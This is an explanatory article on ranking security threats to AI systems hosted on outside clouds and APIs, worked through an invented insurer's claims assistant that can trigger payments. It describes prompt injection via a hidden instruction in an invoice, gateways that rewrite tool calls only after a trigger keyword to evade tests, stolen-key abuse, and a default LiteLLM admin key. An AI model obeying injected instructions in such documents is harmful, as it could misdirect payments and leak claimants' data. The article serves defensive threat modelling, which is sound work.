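# Ranking the threats to AI systems that run on outside clouds and APIs

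## How AI systems come to depend on outside clouds and APIs

Threat ranking means listing what attackers could do to a computer system and deciding which threats to deal with first. Security teams do this for all kinds of systems, but it is harder with AI because the organisation responsible for the system usually owns little of it. The model belongs to one company and runs on hardware that may belong to another, and requests reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another.

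Insurance is one industry where this dependence has grown quickly. The EU's insurance regulator, EIOPA, questioned 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA reported that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, buying finished products or building on models that others have trained.

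### Four ways to get a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable machines can run the model. Organisations commonly use a model in one of four ways, which differ in who holds the weights, machines, logs and keys.

Calling a model provider's API takes the least work. The customer opens an account, receives an API key (a secret string that lets whoever holds it use the service on the owner's account) and sends text. The provider keeps the weights, chooses the machines and writes the logs. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days in logs used to look for abuse. Customers must apply for approval to have their content left out of these logs. Even with approval, some features store data until the customer deletes it.

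The one provider relies on many other companies. OpenAI's list of sub-processors, last updated on July 9, 2026, names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of cloud infrastructure for its API, and Cloudflare as the network that delivers traffic. TaskUs and Accenture help moderate content and may receive samples that OpenAI's models have flagged. All of these companies are fourth parties to OpenAI's customers, meaning suppliers of a supplier.

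A managed endpoint puts a cloud company between the customer and the model's maker. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, sells models from several makers through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each maker's software into accounts that only AWS runs, so the maker cannot access the logs or the customers' prompts. The maker can still set conditions. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires human review for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, so AWS keeps prompts and replies for up to 30 days and may review them itself. AWS retains no prompts or replies for Claude Opus 4.8, which has no such condition.

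The cloud that sells access to a model does not always run it. Customers of Microsoft's Foundry service pay for Claude on their Azure bill, but Anthropic operates the service, either on Azure machines or on its own, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic also receives and reviews content that its safety systems flag. Which company sees a customer's prompts can therefore depend on which cloud the customer buys the model from.

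An inference provider runs models for customers, often open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights for download. Requests to an open-weight model then go to the provider, not the maker. DigitalOcean, which sells such a service, contrasts it with calling DeepSeek's own API, where DeepSeek's retention and training policies apply. How much data the provider keeps depends on the feature. Under Fireworks' *Zero data retention*, prompts to open models stay in temporary memory by default and are never written to disk, but the Batch API has to store the customer's dataset, and the Responses API stores whole conversations for up to 30 days unless the caller switches storage off.

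Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples, leaves more data in outside storage. According to Fireworks' *Secure Training*, datasets uploaded for managed training stay in Google's cloud storage until the customer deletes them, and Fireworks keeps intermediate copies of the model for 30 days. Customers can reduce this exposure by keeping the dataset in their own storage or by holding the encryption key for whatever Fireworks stores.

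Finally, an organisation can install a model on rented machines and offer it to others through its own API. It then holds the weights, writes the logs and issues the keys, but someone else owns the hardware. How much that owner could read varies a great deal. AWS says that its Nitro servers give its staff no way to log in to the host or read a customer's memory. Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting graphics processors from many owners, warns in its *Security FAQ* that protection from those owners "varies significantly". It says that the best data centres have extensive physical security, while individual hosts may have less formal measures.

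| Arrangement | Weights | Machines | Provider-side logs | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider's API | Provider | Provider and the clouds it rents | Provider | Provider issues, customer stores |
| Managed endpoint in a cloud | Maker owns them; the cloud often runs a copy | Cloud, sometimes the maker | Cloud, or the maker where it operates the service | Cloud issues, customer stores |
| Inference provider | Public, except for fine-tuned versions | Inference provider and the clouds it rents | Inference provider | Inference provider issues, customer stores |
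| Model on rented machines | Customer has a copy | Landlord owns, customer operates | Customer, for the model; landlord, for the rental account | Customer issues keys to its own API |

### An insurer as a worked example

Take an invented insurer with a claims assistant. It has seven parts:

- a web application, in which claimants and the insurer's staff ask about a claim
- a gateway, which passes requests to the model services and stores the keys for all of them
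- a managed endpoint in a cloud, whose model answers the questions
- an inference provider, which has fine-tuned an open-weight model on old claims and runs it to write summaries
- a store of claims documents, including medical reports, repair invoices and bank details
- a payment tool, a program that pays a claim when the model calls it
- an API that the insurer sells to brokers, who connect their own software to the assistant.

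The insurer runs the web application, the gateway and the document store in its own account at the same cloud that supplies the managed endpoint. It added the gateway for the usual reasons, which *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists as managing keys in one place, switching between models, cutting costs and falling back on a second model when the first fails. The broker API makes the insurer a provider as well as a customer, so the insurer's cloud is a fourth party to the brokers.

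### One request, from browser to model and back

Suppose a claimant asks the assistant when the insurer will pay for a damaged roof.

1. The browser encrypts the question with TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, and sends it. Malicious software or a browser extension on the claimant's device can read or change the text before that happens.
2. The web application decrypts the question, fetches documents about the claim and combines them with the insurer's own instructions into a prompt. The insurer's administrators can read and change all of it. The people who wrote the documents have some influence too: a roofer's invoice could include a sentence addressed to the model, an attack called prompt injection.
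3. The gateway decrypts the prompt, attaches the key for the managed endpoint and opens a new encrypted connection. Whoever controls the gateway can read or rewrite the prompt, and so could a supplier who slipped malicious code into the gateway's software.
4. The cloud decrypts the prompt and runs the model. For some models it also keeps a copy that its staff may review.
5. The reply returns through the gateway and the web application to the browser, and each of them can change it on the way. If the reply contains a tool call, a structured instruction to run a program, the web application carries it out. In this system that can mean a payment.

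When the assistant needs a summary, the gateway also sends documents to the inference provider, adding that company and the cloud it rents to the list. Direct calls to a model provider also pass through intermediaries. For example, OpenAI has Cloudflare's service decrypt requests sent to its US and EU regional addresses.

TLS protects text between two stops, but the text is readable at each stop. Every prompt, reply and key passes through the gateway. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest gateway operator could alter a tool call, swap a software package for a malicious one with a similar name, or copy passwords out of the traffic. The program at the other end cannot check whether the reply it receives is exactly what the model produced.

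Some organisations buy gateway service from an outside company. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 such companies and compared the results with those from the official APIs. Five companies reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) than the official API did for identical requests. Four returned tool calls although the request had forbidden them, but only in the first of two rounds of testing. The researchers confirmed no injected malicious content in 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and setup requests.

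That last result is only mildly reassuring. Xie and colleagues note that an operator can set tampering to start only when a chosen keyword appears or after a set number of requests. A short test would then miss it. Comparing answers also cannot reveal whether a company stores the conversations.

Confidential computing can prevent this reading in transit, though the insurer does not have this protection. The processor seals off a region of memory that even the machine's operator cannot read, and issues a signed proof of which code is running inside. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, neither Cohere, which provides the model, nor the cloud host can read prompts sent to that service. Xie and colleagues built a gateway on the same principle. Assuming nobody attacks the hardware itself, it blocked every kind of tampering they tried. It added about six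 milliseconds to each request.

### Threat, vulnerability and risk

Security writers use the basic terms loosely. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects many definitions of "threat". In most of them a threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm, but NIST also lists one in which it is the likelihood of such an event. A ranking needs the terms kept apart:

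- A vulnerability is a weakness in the way people have designed, built, connected or run a system. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, include weaknesses that somebody could trigger by accident.
- The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can reach a system, send it something or take something from it, which is close to the wording of NIST's *attack surface* entry.
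- A threat is something an attacker could do to the system that would cause harm.
- Likelihood is how probable it is that an attack succeeds within a stated period, here one year.
- Impact is how much harm a successful attack does.
- Risk is likelihood and impact taken together, as in several of the definitions that NIST collects.

Say a developer at the insurer pastes the key for the managed endpoint into a code repository that 300 employees and contractors can read. The vulnerability is the exposed key. The repository is part of the attack surface, and so is the endpoint, which accepts the key from any address on the internet. The threat is that somebody takes the key and runs models at the insurer's expense. If the security team estimates a 10% chance of that within a year and a bill of €40,000, those figures are the likelihood and the impact. Multiplying them gives one simple measure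 of the risk, €4,000 a year.

The differences matter once the team starts fixing things. A €5,000 spending cap lowers the impact, which reduces the risk to €500 without changing the likelihood. Accepting the key only from the gateway's address lowers the likelihood but leaves the key just as exposed. Cancelling the key and keeping its replacement out of the repository removes the vulnerability.

### More threats than a team can treat

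An exposed key is one of many threats. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works that propose attacks on systems built around language models, or defences against them. They argue that a team with limited resources has to know which threats to concentrate on. A team can't simply adopt a published ranking, because the threats that apply depend on how its system is built, including who writes the prompts, whether customers share a model, and what tools the model can use.

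Natanzi and Tang distinguish seven kinds of attacker, from a user who can only type prompts to an insider with access to logs and settings. Pairing each kind with each of the seven parts of the insurer's system gives 49 combinations, a rough indication of how many threats there are to consider. Some pairings contain no threats, but others contain several, and many concern machines that the insurer can neither inspect nor repair.

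Starting from what an attacker would want makes the list easier to handle. Four goals matter most to the insurer.

- *Use the insurer's paid model access.* Security researchers call this LLMjacking. The attacker needs a working key or cloud login and may have no interest in insurance at all. The gateway stores such keys, and every broker has one for the insurer's own API.
- *Read claims.* The document store is the obvious place to look, but the same material turns up in prompts that the cloud retains and in the examples the insurer sent away for fine-tuning.
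- *Cause a false payment.* An attacker could hide instructions in an invoice, alter a reply at the gateway or steal an employee's login.
- *Stop the service.* An attacker could flood the web application with requests, or disable the cloud account on which most of the system depends.

One attack can serve more than one of these goals. A thief who runs enough work through a stolen key will use up the insurer's quota at the managed endpoint, and the claims assistant will stop answering.

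## Mapping the system and what each provider holds

Before listing threats, a security team needs to know what the system consists of and which companies can affect it. The team draws a data flow diagram, marks the trust boundaries, and then makes a table with one row for each outside party.

An ordinary software inventory can miss parts of an AI system. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that conventional security assessments often overlook risks specific to AI. They group the components to check into models, data, software, the run-time environment and hardware.

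### Drawing the diagram

A data flow diagram has four kinds of element:

- external entities, the people and outside systems that send or receive data
- processes, the programs that do something with the data
- data stores, where data stays between uses
- data flows, arrows labelled with what they carry.

On the insurer's diagram, the external entities are claimants, staff, the brokers' software and the bank that makes the payments. The web application, the gateway, the broker API, the payment tool and the two models are processes. The data stores are the claims documents and, less obviously, the keys inside the gateway, the prompts the cloud retains and the training examples at the inference provider.

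The team can start by tracing one request from end to end, such as the claimant's question about the damaged roof, and then trace a broker's request, a payment and a fine-tuning run the same way. After that, the team adds the traffic that no customer starts, including software updates, backups, administrators' logins and logs sent to monitoring tools.

A trust boundary is a line where data or commands pass between parts that different people control or that hold different privileges. To find the boundaries, the team takes each arrow in turn and asks whether another organisation controls the far end, and whether the far end can do something that the near end cannot. If either answer is yes, it draws a line across the arrow. The insurer gets these boundaries:

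- between claimants' browsers and the web application, and between the brokers' software and the broker API
- between the gateway and the managed endpoint, because the insurer administers one and the cloud administers the other, even though both run at the same cloud
- between the gateway and the inference provider, with another between that provider and the cloud it rents
- between the web application and the payment tool, which both belong to the insurer, because only the payment tool can move money.

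When a claimant uploads a roofer's invoice, the invoice crosses a boundary and is saved in the insurer's own store. The web application later copies its text into a prompt. That arrow on the diagram crosses no boundary, so a reader could assume the text came from the insurer. The team can prevent this by writing "text from outsiders" on every arrow that carries the text, from the upload to the model.

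### One row for each outside party

The table adds details that don't fit in the diagram. For each party, it lists the keys the party holds, the data it stores and for how long, what it can change, what else its access reaches, and its own suppliers. The table omits claimants and roofers because they hold no keys to the insurer's systems and store nothing for it.

| Outside party | Keys | Data it stores, and for how long | What it can change | What else its access reaches | Its own suppliers |
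|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Issues the endpoint's key; stores all the gateway's keys | Claims documents until the insurer deletes them; prompts and replies for up to 30 days | Anything in the insurer's account | The payment tool, through the web application | Equipment makers and support contractors |
| Maker of the endpoint's model | None | None | The model, when it releases a new version | Nothing at the insurer | Unknown |
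| Inference provider | Issues the key for summaries; holds a key to the insurer's document store | Training examples until the insurer deletes them; intermediate copies of the model for 30 days | The fine-tuned model and its summaries | Every claims document | The cloud it rents |
| Maker of the gateway software | None, but its code handles all the gateway's keys | None | Every prompt, reply and tool call, through an update | Both model services | Authors of the open-source packages it uses |
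| Bank | Issues the payment tool's key | Payment records, for as long as the law requires | Whether a payment goes through | Nothing else | Payment networks |
| Each broker | A key to the insurer's API | Answers about its clients' claims, for as long as it likes | The prompts it sends | Other brokers' clients, if the API checks only that a key is valid | Makers of its software |

Filling in the table turned up a key that the insurer once gave the inference provider to collect old claims for fine-tuning. Nobody cancelled the key afterwards, and it opens the whole document store.

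Keys often give more access than their purpose requires. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that during the Fireworks breaches of October 2026, a key issued by the coding-software company Cursor opened a store of records from coding agents, and credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension. Gateways can give even more access. The cloud security company Wiz tested 3,074 exposed gateways running LiteLLM, a common gateway program, and 294 accepted the example administrator key "sk-1234". The example key exposed the model providers' keys and, in Wiz's tests, opened a way into cloud accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026).

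The entries come from contracts, providers' documentation, published lists of sub-processors and the team's own cloud settings. Each entry needs a source and a date, because providers change their rules. In June 2026, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's Bedrock service had to let AWS send their prompts and replies to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Securosis, a security research firm, noted that AWS described the data as leaving its security boundary, while Anthropic's support page placed it in the customer's AWS environment. By November AWS had taken over reviewing the prompts and replies, so an insurer still using its June table would list the wrong company as the reader of its prompts.

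### Who has to secure what

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under a shared responsibility model. AWS is responsible for the infrastructure that runs its cloud, while customers are responsible for their content and for configuring the services they use. Microsoft divides an AI system into the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. The customer's share of the security work depends on whether it buys a finished application, a platform to build on, or bare infrastructure.

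A model provider's API, a managed endpoint and an inference provider are all platforms in this sense. A model on rented machines uses bare infrastructure. The division for the four arrangements looks roughly like this:

| Work | Model provider's API | Managed endpoint | Inference provider | Rented machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the hardware | Provider and its clouds | Cloud | Inference provider and its clouds | Landlord |
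| Updating the software that runs the model | Provider | Cloud | Inference provider | Customer |
| Protecting the model's files | Provider | Cloud | Inference provider | Customer |
| Deciding who may use the customer's keys | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Limiting what the model can read and do | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The division of responsibility between customer and provider is nearly the same in the first three arrangements, although the providers differ. Customers who rent machines are responsible for much more, including some of the work of maintaining software the cloud supplies. For example, Google Cloud publishes new versions of its ready-made machine images when someone finds a vulnerability in them, but customers have to set their services to use the latest version or upgrade by hand.

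The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, tried to settle such questions in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). The framework's main rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party. In one of its examples, a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model's maker is accountable for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping customers' processes apart, the application's developer for checking inputs and restricting access to data, and the organisation that deploys the chatbot for classifying the data and having an incident plan. The insurer built its own assistant, so it has the duties of both developer and deployer.

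The framework's summary matrix is less useful because, for managed platforms, it marks the customer's role as "shared" in three of five layers. It would not show, for example, who should have cancelled a key. A team has to break the layers into individual tasks before it can name one owner for each.

Several tasks are easy to mistake for the provider's:

- *Turning off data retention.* On Bedrock the setting applies to one region at a time, and new accounts start with each model's own default. A company can forbid changes to the setting across all its accounts, but AWS's *Automate Bedrock Zero Data Retention Across All Accounts in Your Organization* warns that this does not switch retention off. An administrator who skips that step locks the default in place.
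- *Noticing when somebody changes that setting.* Securosis found in June that one call could change it for a whole account, and that the call used a different source name in the logs from the rest of Bedrock. A monitor looking for the usual name would miss it.
- *Filtering what reaches the model.* Microsoft builds safety filters into its platform but says that an application needs its own, covering prompts, plugins and connections to data. A general filter has no way of knowing which invoices the insurer should pay.
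- *Watching for attacks and responding to them.* Google Cloud expects customers to monitor their own applications. AWS handles incidents in Bedrock itself, but according to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* the customer handles those on its own side. A key stolen from the insurer's code repository would be the insurer's incident.

### Tracing components further back

The provider table's last column is the hardest to fill, because it covers companies with which the insurer has no contract. Few organisations seem able to trace their AI systems that far. Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre and the innovation company Plexal surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Of these people, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors over trust or compliance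 problems.

These percentages correspond to 14 and five people, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in general. The participants were also unusually well placed to know, since their employers included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group. A medium-sized insurer is unlikely to do better.

Drawing on the workshop, Plexal and GCSCC describe eleven "grey zones" where control or accountability is unclear, which helps explain why tracing is difficult. One is the model API, whose users see little of the training data or the infrastructure behind it. Another is the tools that build and update software, which fetch packages automatically and may be maintained by several teams or vendors. A third arises when staff use AI tools without approval, because the security team does not know about those suppliers.

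A bill of materials is one way to record such components. For ordinary software, it lists a program's packages with their versions and suppliers. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, ideally with each model's origin, licence, training data and cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). The insurer could get most of this for its summary model. The base model's weights are public, the insurer chose the claims for fine-tuning, and the inference provider could supply a hash of the finished model and a list of the software that runs it.

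For the managed endpoint, the insurer can list the model's name and version, the region and the cloud in the bill of materials. It cannot hash the weights because it has never held them, and it may not know what data the maker trained on or what filters the cloud has put around the model. If the provider changed the weights, training data or filters but kept the version name, the bill of materials would look the same. The bill of materials also leaves out keys, permissions and retention periods, so even a complete one cannot replace the provider table.

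Standard formats for these lists already exist. CycloneDX, a widely used format for software bills of materials, has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and its main rival, SPDX, has covered them since 2024. Adoption is much harder to measure. Plexal and GCSCC recommended AI bills of materials in March 2026 as a defence against poisoned data and models, but they didn't report how many participants had one. Most of the participants' organisations would have struggled to complete one, since 14 of 18 people reported limited or partial visibility.

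### What maps leave out

The most dangerous gaps are often things that somebody set up for a good reason and then forgot. A developer opens a test account with a model provider, copies in some real claims and moves to another job. The account still has a working key and, depending on the provider, may still have the claims. Expense reports and card statements would reveal the account, as would a list of keys that nobody has used for months. The company's own old systems cause similar trouble. OpenCode, which makes a coding tool, blamed a "legacy system" for its October 2026 breach, according to *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). The breach may have exposed AI provider keys belonging to 1.4% of OpenCode's users (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). Regularly scanning the company's own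 internet addresses and comparing the results with the diagram can find such systems.

Access granted to a former supplier is harder to spot, because it sits in the customer's settings and costs nothing. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing company, had created roles in their AWS accounts that Qubole's account could use. In October 2026 an attacker used credentials from Qubole's account to enter many customers' systems through these roles, copying files and looking for more passwords. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) found that most of the roles were otherwise unused. Each request to use a role required an identifier agreed between Qubole and the customer, but the attacker supplied one every time and every request succeeded.

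To find roles like these, a team can list every role that trusts an outside account and check when that account last used it. In most of the affected systems that Morrow and colleagues examined, the attacker's requests were the only ones from Qubole's account that month, so an alert on any use after a long silence would have caught them. AWS's management logs record that somebody assumed a role and listed the storage, but not which files they read. To record that, the customer has to switch on more detailed logging beforehand.

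Service accounts are for programs rather than people, and they often start with broad permissions so that the software works the first time. The diagram may show one arrow from the gateway to one model while the account behind it can call every model in every region. Read and McCarthy describe a stolen key with permission to use models across regions. The thief mostly avoided the rate limits by spreading the calls over many regions. Comparing an account's permissions with those it has used in the past three months shows how much of its access is unnecessary.

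Evaluation jobs run a set of test questions through a model and score the answers. They need keys, which developers tend to leave in the job's settings on the vendor's machines. In the first Fireworks breach, the attackers reached secrets stored by some customers' evaluation jobs, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). If each job has its own key, the model provider's usage records show which jobs are running, and any key with traffic but no entry in the table points to something missing from the map.

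Telemetry vendors collect prompts, replies and error messages so that developers can find faults. A developer may need only a few lines of code to add one, and a second copy of the conversations then builds up at a company the security team has never assessed. Some vendors also hold their customers' AI provider keys. In May 2026 hackers entered an AWS account belonging to Braintrust, which sells evaluation and monitoring tools, and obtained such keys, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*.

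The network records of the web application and the gateway will show traffic to such a vendor, even if the team left it off the diagram. Suppose the insurer finds that its gateway has been sending every prompt and reply to a monitoring company since a trial in the spring. The company keeps them for 90 days and holds a key for the managed endpoint, which it uses to score the assistant's answers. The table now needs a seventh row, because a company the insurer hadn't counted also stores claimants' medical reports.

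## Listing the threats

With the monitoring company on the map, the insurer's security team can go through it part by part and write down what an attacker could do to each. The best-known checklist for this is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed and uses on its own products. The name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat:

- **Spoofing** is pretending to be another user or program.
- **Tampering** is changing data or software without permission.
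- **Repudiation** is doing something and being able to deny it afterwards.
- **Information disclosure** is obtaining private information.
- **Denial of service** is making part of a system unavailable to the people who need it.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining rights that the system normally withholds.

Some categories don't apply to every element of a data flow diagram. *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) reproduces a chart in which external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. In the same chart, data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and processes are open to all six categories.

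The team checks the gateway and the managed endpoint for six kinds of threat each, because both are processes, and checks the flow of documents to the inference provider for only three.

| Category | Gateway | Managed endpoint | Flow to the inference provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief with the endpoint's key sends requests as if from the gateway | A fake server poses as the endpoint and collects prompts | – |
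| Tampering | A malicious update rewrites tool calls | Somebody switches off the filters around the model | Somebody alters documents or summaries on the way |
| Repudiation | An administrator redirects traffic and deletes the log entry | Several programs share one key, so nobody can show which made a call | – |
| Information disclosure | An intruder copies the stored keys | A cloud employee reads retained prompts | Somebody reads medical reports on the way |
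| Denial of service | A flood of requests overloads it | A thief uses up the insurer's quota | Somebody blocks the connection and summaries stop |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains an administrator's rights | A claimant gets the model to call a tool that claimants cannot use | – |

The team also writes down its assumptions, because they determine which threats belong in the table. If it assumes that TLS works properly between the gateway and the inference provider, the threats of someone reading or altering documents in transit largely disappear, but the team still has to examine the processes at both ends of that connection.

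Prompt injection fits badly into STRIDE's six categories. The security company Sophos applied STRIDE to AI systems while OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, was drafting its first list of threats to language models. Sophos put prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering in its table, and linked it to information disclosure in the text. If a roofer's invoice arrives through the normal upload page with an instruction hidden in it, the attacker has not impersonated anybody or broken into anything. A team that looks only for familiar examples of the six categories could easily miss the attack.

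Moia and colleagues reworded the categories for language models to reduce this problem. Their version of tampering covers training data, documents fetched for a prompt, and the model's inputs and outputs. Their version of denial of service includes wasting API usage that the owner pays for.

### Catalogues of attacks on AI

A team can check its STRIDE table against catalogues of known attacks. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or copying data out. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0 (November 2025) had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies, and MITRE issued version 5.4.0 in February 2026.

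The catalogue changes quickly. Version 5.0.0 had only 66 techniques when MITRE released it earlier that autumn, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). That release also added a label for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for instance, means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The insurer can use these labels to separate laboratory results from better-established attacks, but it can't turn them into probabilities.

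ATLAS is most useful to the insurer for working out how an attacker would reach a goal. "Somebody causes a false payment" is too vague to rank until the insurer adds the techniques involved, such as a hidden instruction in an invoice followed by a call to the payment tool. In 2025, MITRE began adding techniques specific to agents, systems in which a model takes actions by itself, and worked with the security company Zenity on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques. In February 2026, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that the attackers relied on. A defence against one of these could stop several attacks.

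Many of the threats to the insurer involve ordinary intrusions, such as logging in with a stolen password. MITRE covers these in ATT&CK, its older and more general catalogue. Version 20, from October 2026, also added techniques focused on AI, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). The insurer needs to consult both catalogues.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published MAESTRO in 2025. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the surrounding ecosystem of agents. A team lists threats to each layer and then looks for attacks that pass from one layer to another.

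The insurer would find its forgotten monitoring company when it checked MAESTRO's layer for evaluation and observability. It would then look for attacks across layers and find that the company holds a key an intruder could use to reach the managed endpoint. However, MAESTRO's layers give little information about ownership. One cloud may run several layers, so the team still needs its provider table to see what a single break-in could reach.

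### How OWASP orders its lists

OWASP publishes two relevant top-ten lists. Its list for language model applications, updated in August 2026, covers models used as software components. Its list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that use tools, remember earlier sessions and take actions with further consequences. The agentic list includes hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. Both lists apply to the insurer's assistant because it can call a payment tool.

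Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the order of the language model list and its changes since 2025. The examples here come from the insurer.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An invoice contains instructions to the assistant |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A claimant sees somebody else's medical report |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The payment tool will pay any amount to any account |
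| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | A gateway update contains malicious code |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | False training examples distort the claim summaries |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A thief runs up the bill with a stolen key |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | A summary gives the wrong repair cost |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | A claimant extracts the instructions about fraud checks |
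| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search by meaning returns another client's file |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A reply makes the browser send claim details to a stranger's website |

Three-quarters of the weight in this order comes from a vote among practitioners and one-quarter from recorded incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. The project's automatic classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of them. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data could not override the practitioners' judgement.

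The differences between the vote and the incident record were most informative for two entries, prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes this gap to teams working hard to stop prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record.

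OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it, because they would look the same if many attacks succeeded and nobody reported them. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in products that other people use, so a hidden instruction that fooled one insurer's private assistant would probably never appear there. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the insurer is safe from prompt injection or that its defences work.

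A published top-ten list ranks threats across an industry, so it cannot rank them for one system. A company whose chatbot has no tools can put excessive agency near the bottom, while the insurer might put it first because its assistant can pay out money. Stolen keys, one of the insurer's main worries, are only part of the sixth entry on the language model list, and that list has no entry for an attacker who shuts down the insurer's cloud account. The team should use OWASP's entries to check for omissions and ignore their ranking.

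### Severity levels and deployment scenarios

The review by Moia and colleagues comes closer to a ranking because it gives each threat a severity level. The researchers drew 52 threats from the literature, of which six concern a model's development and 46 concern its operation. They rated each threat using both OWASP's Risk Rating and CVSS, which scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

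The two methods often disagreed. OWASP's method rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated none that high. The six included stealing API keys and running up a bill on somebody else's account. Both matter a great deal to the insurer, but CVSS rated them medium.

Moia and colleagues describe their ratings as interpretations rather than exact measurements. They assumed that each system had the weakness the attacker needed, and they left out harm to the business. The insurer can use the ratings to judge how serious a technical attack might be, but not whether its own gateway is open to it or what a leaked medical report would cost.

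The researchers then applied STRIDE to four deployments: developing a model on a company's premises, running a chatbot on a user's device, running an application in a shared cloud, and running an agent partly on a device and partly in a cloud. The cloud application most resembles the insurer's assistant. Its highest-scoring threat, at 7.1, was an attacker getting the application to run malicious code that the model wrote. Impersonating a user scored 6.4 there but only 5.0 for the chatbot on a device, where an attacker would first need to get hold of the device or infect it with malware.

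Moia and colleagues found neither outside clouds nor an organisation's own machines safer overall. An organisation that runs its own machines has to buy, install and configure firewalls, access controls and other defences, but it doesn't have to trust another company. A cloud supplies those defences ready to switch on, but customers who keep the default settings may still be exposed. Moia and colleagues suggest the choice may depend on how far an organisation will trust someone else with highly sensitive information.

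The researchers consider one threat, an attack by an insider, more likely in a cloud, because the provider's staff may have access as well as the organisation's own. CVSS hides this difference by giving the insider threat the same score whether or not the system runs in a cloud. The researchers reached their view by reasoning and did not count how often insiders attacked each kind of system. It still gives the insurer a reason to list an insider at the cloud provider separately from one of its own employees.

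### How much a careful team misses

*Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) repeats four standard questions for threat modeling: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? The last is hard to answer because a team can't know how many threats it has missed.

Scandariato and colleagues studied STRIDE with 57 computer science students in the final year of their master's degree. In the main part of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams, applying STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers. The teams had lectures on the method, Microsoft's catalogue of common threats and about 50 pages of documentation. Two security experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system, then counted the threats each team found, overlooked or got wrong.

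On average, the ten student teams each found 21 threats, overlooked 39 and listed five that were incorrect. Average precision, the share of listed threats that are correct, was about 81%. Average recall, the share of existing threats that a team finds, was about 36%.

Results varied widely between teams. One team found 53 threats and missed two, but also listed 15 incorrect ones, while another found eight and missed 52. The teams spent about 25 hours each on average, and those that spent longer did not reliably find more threats.

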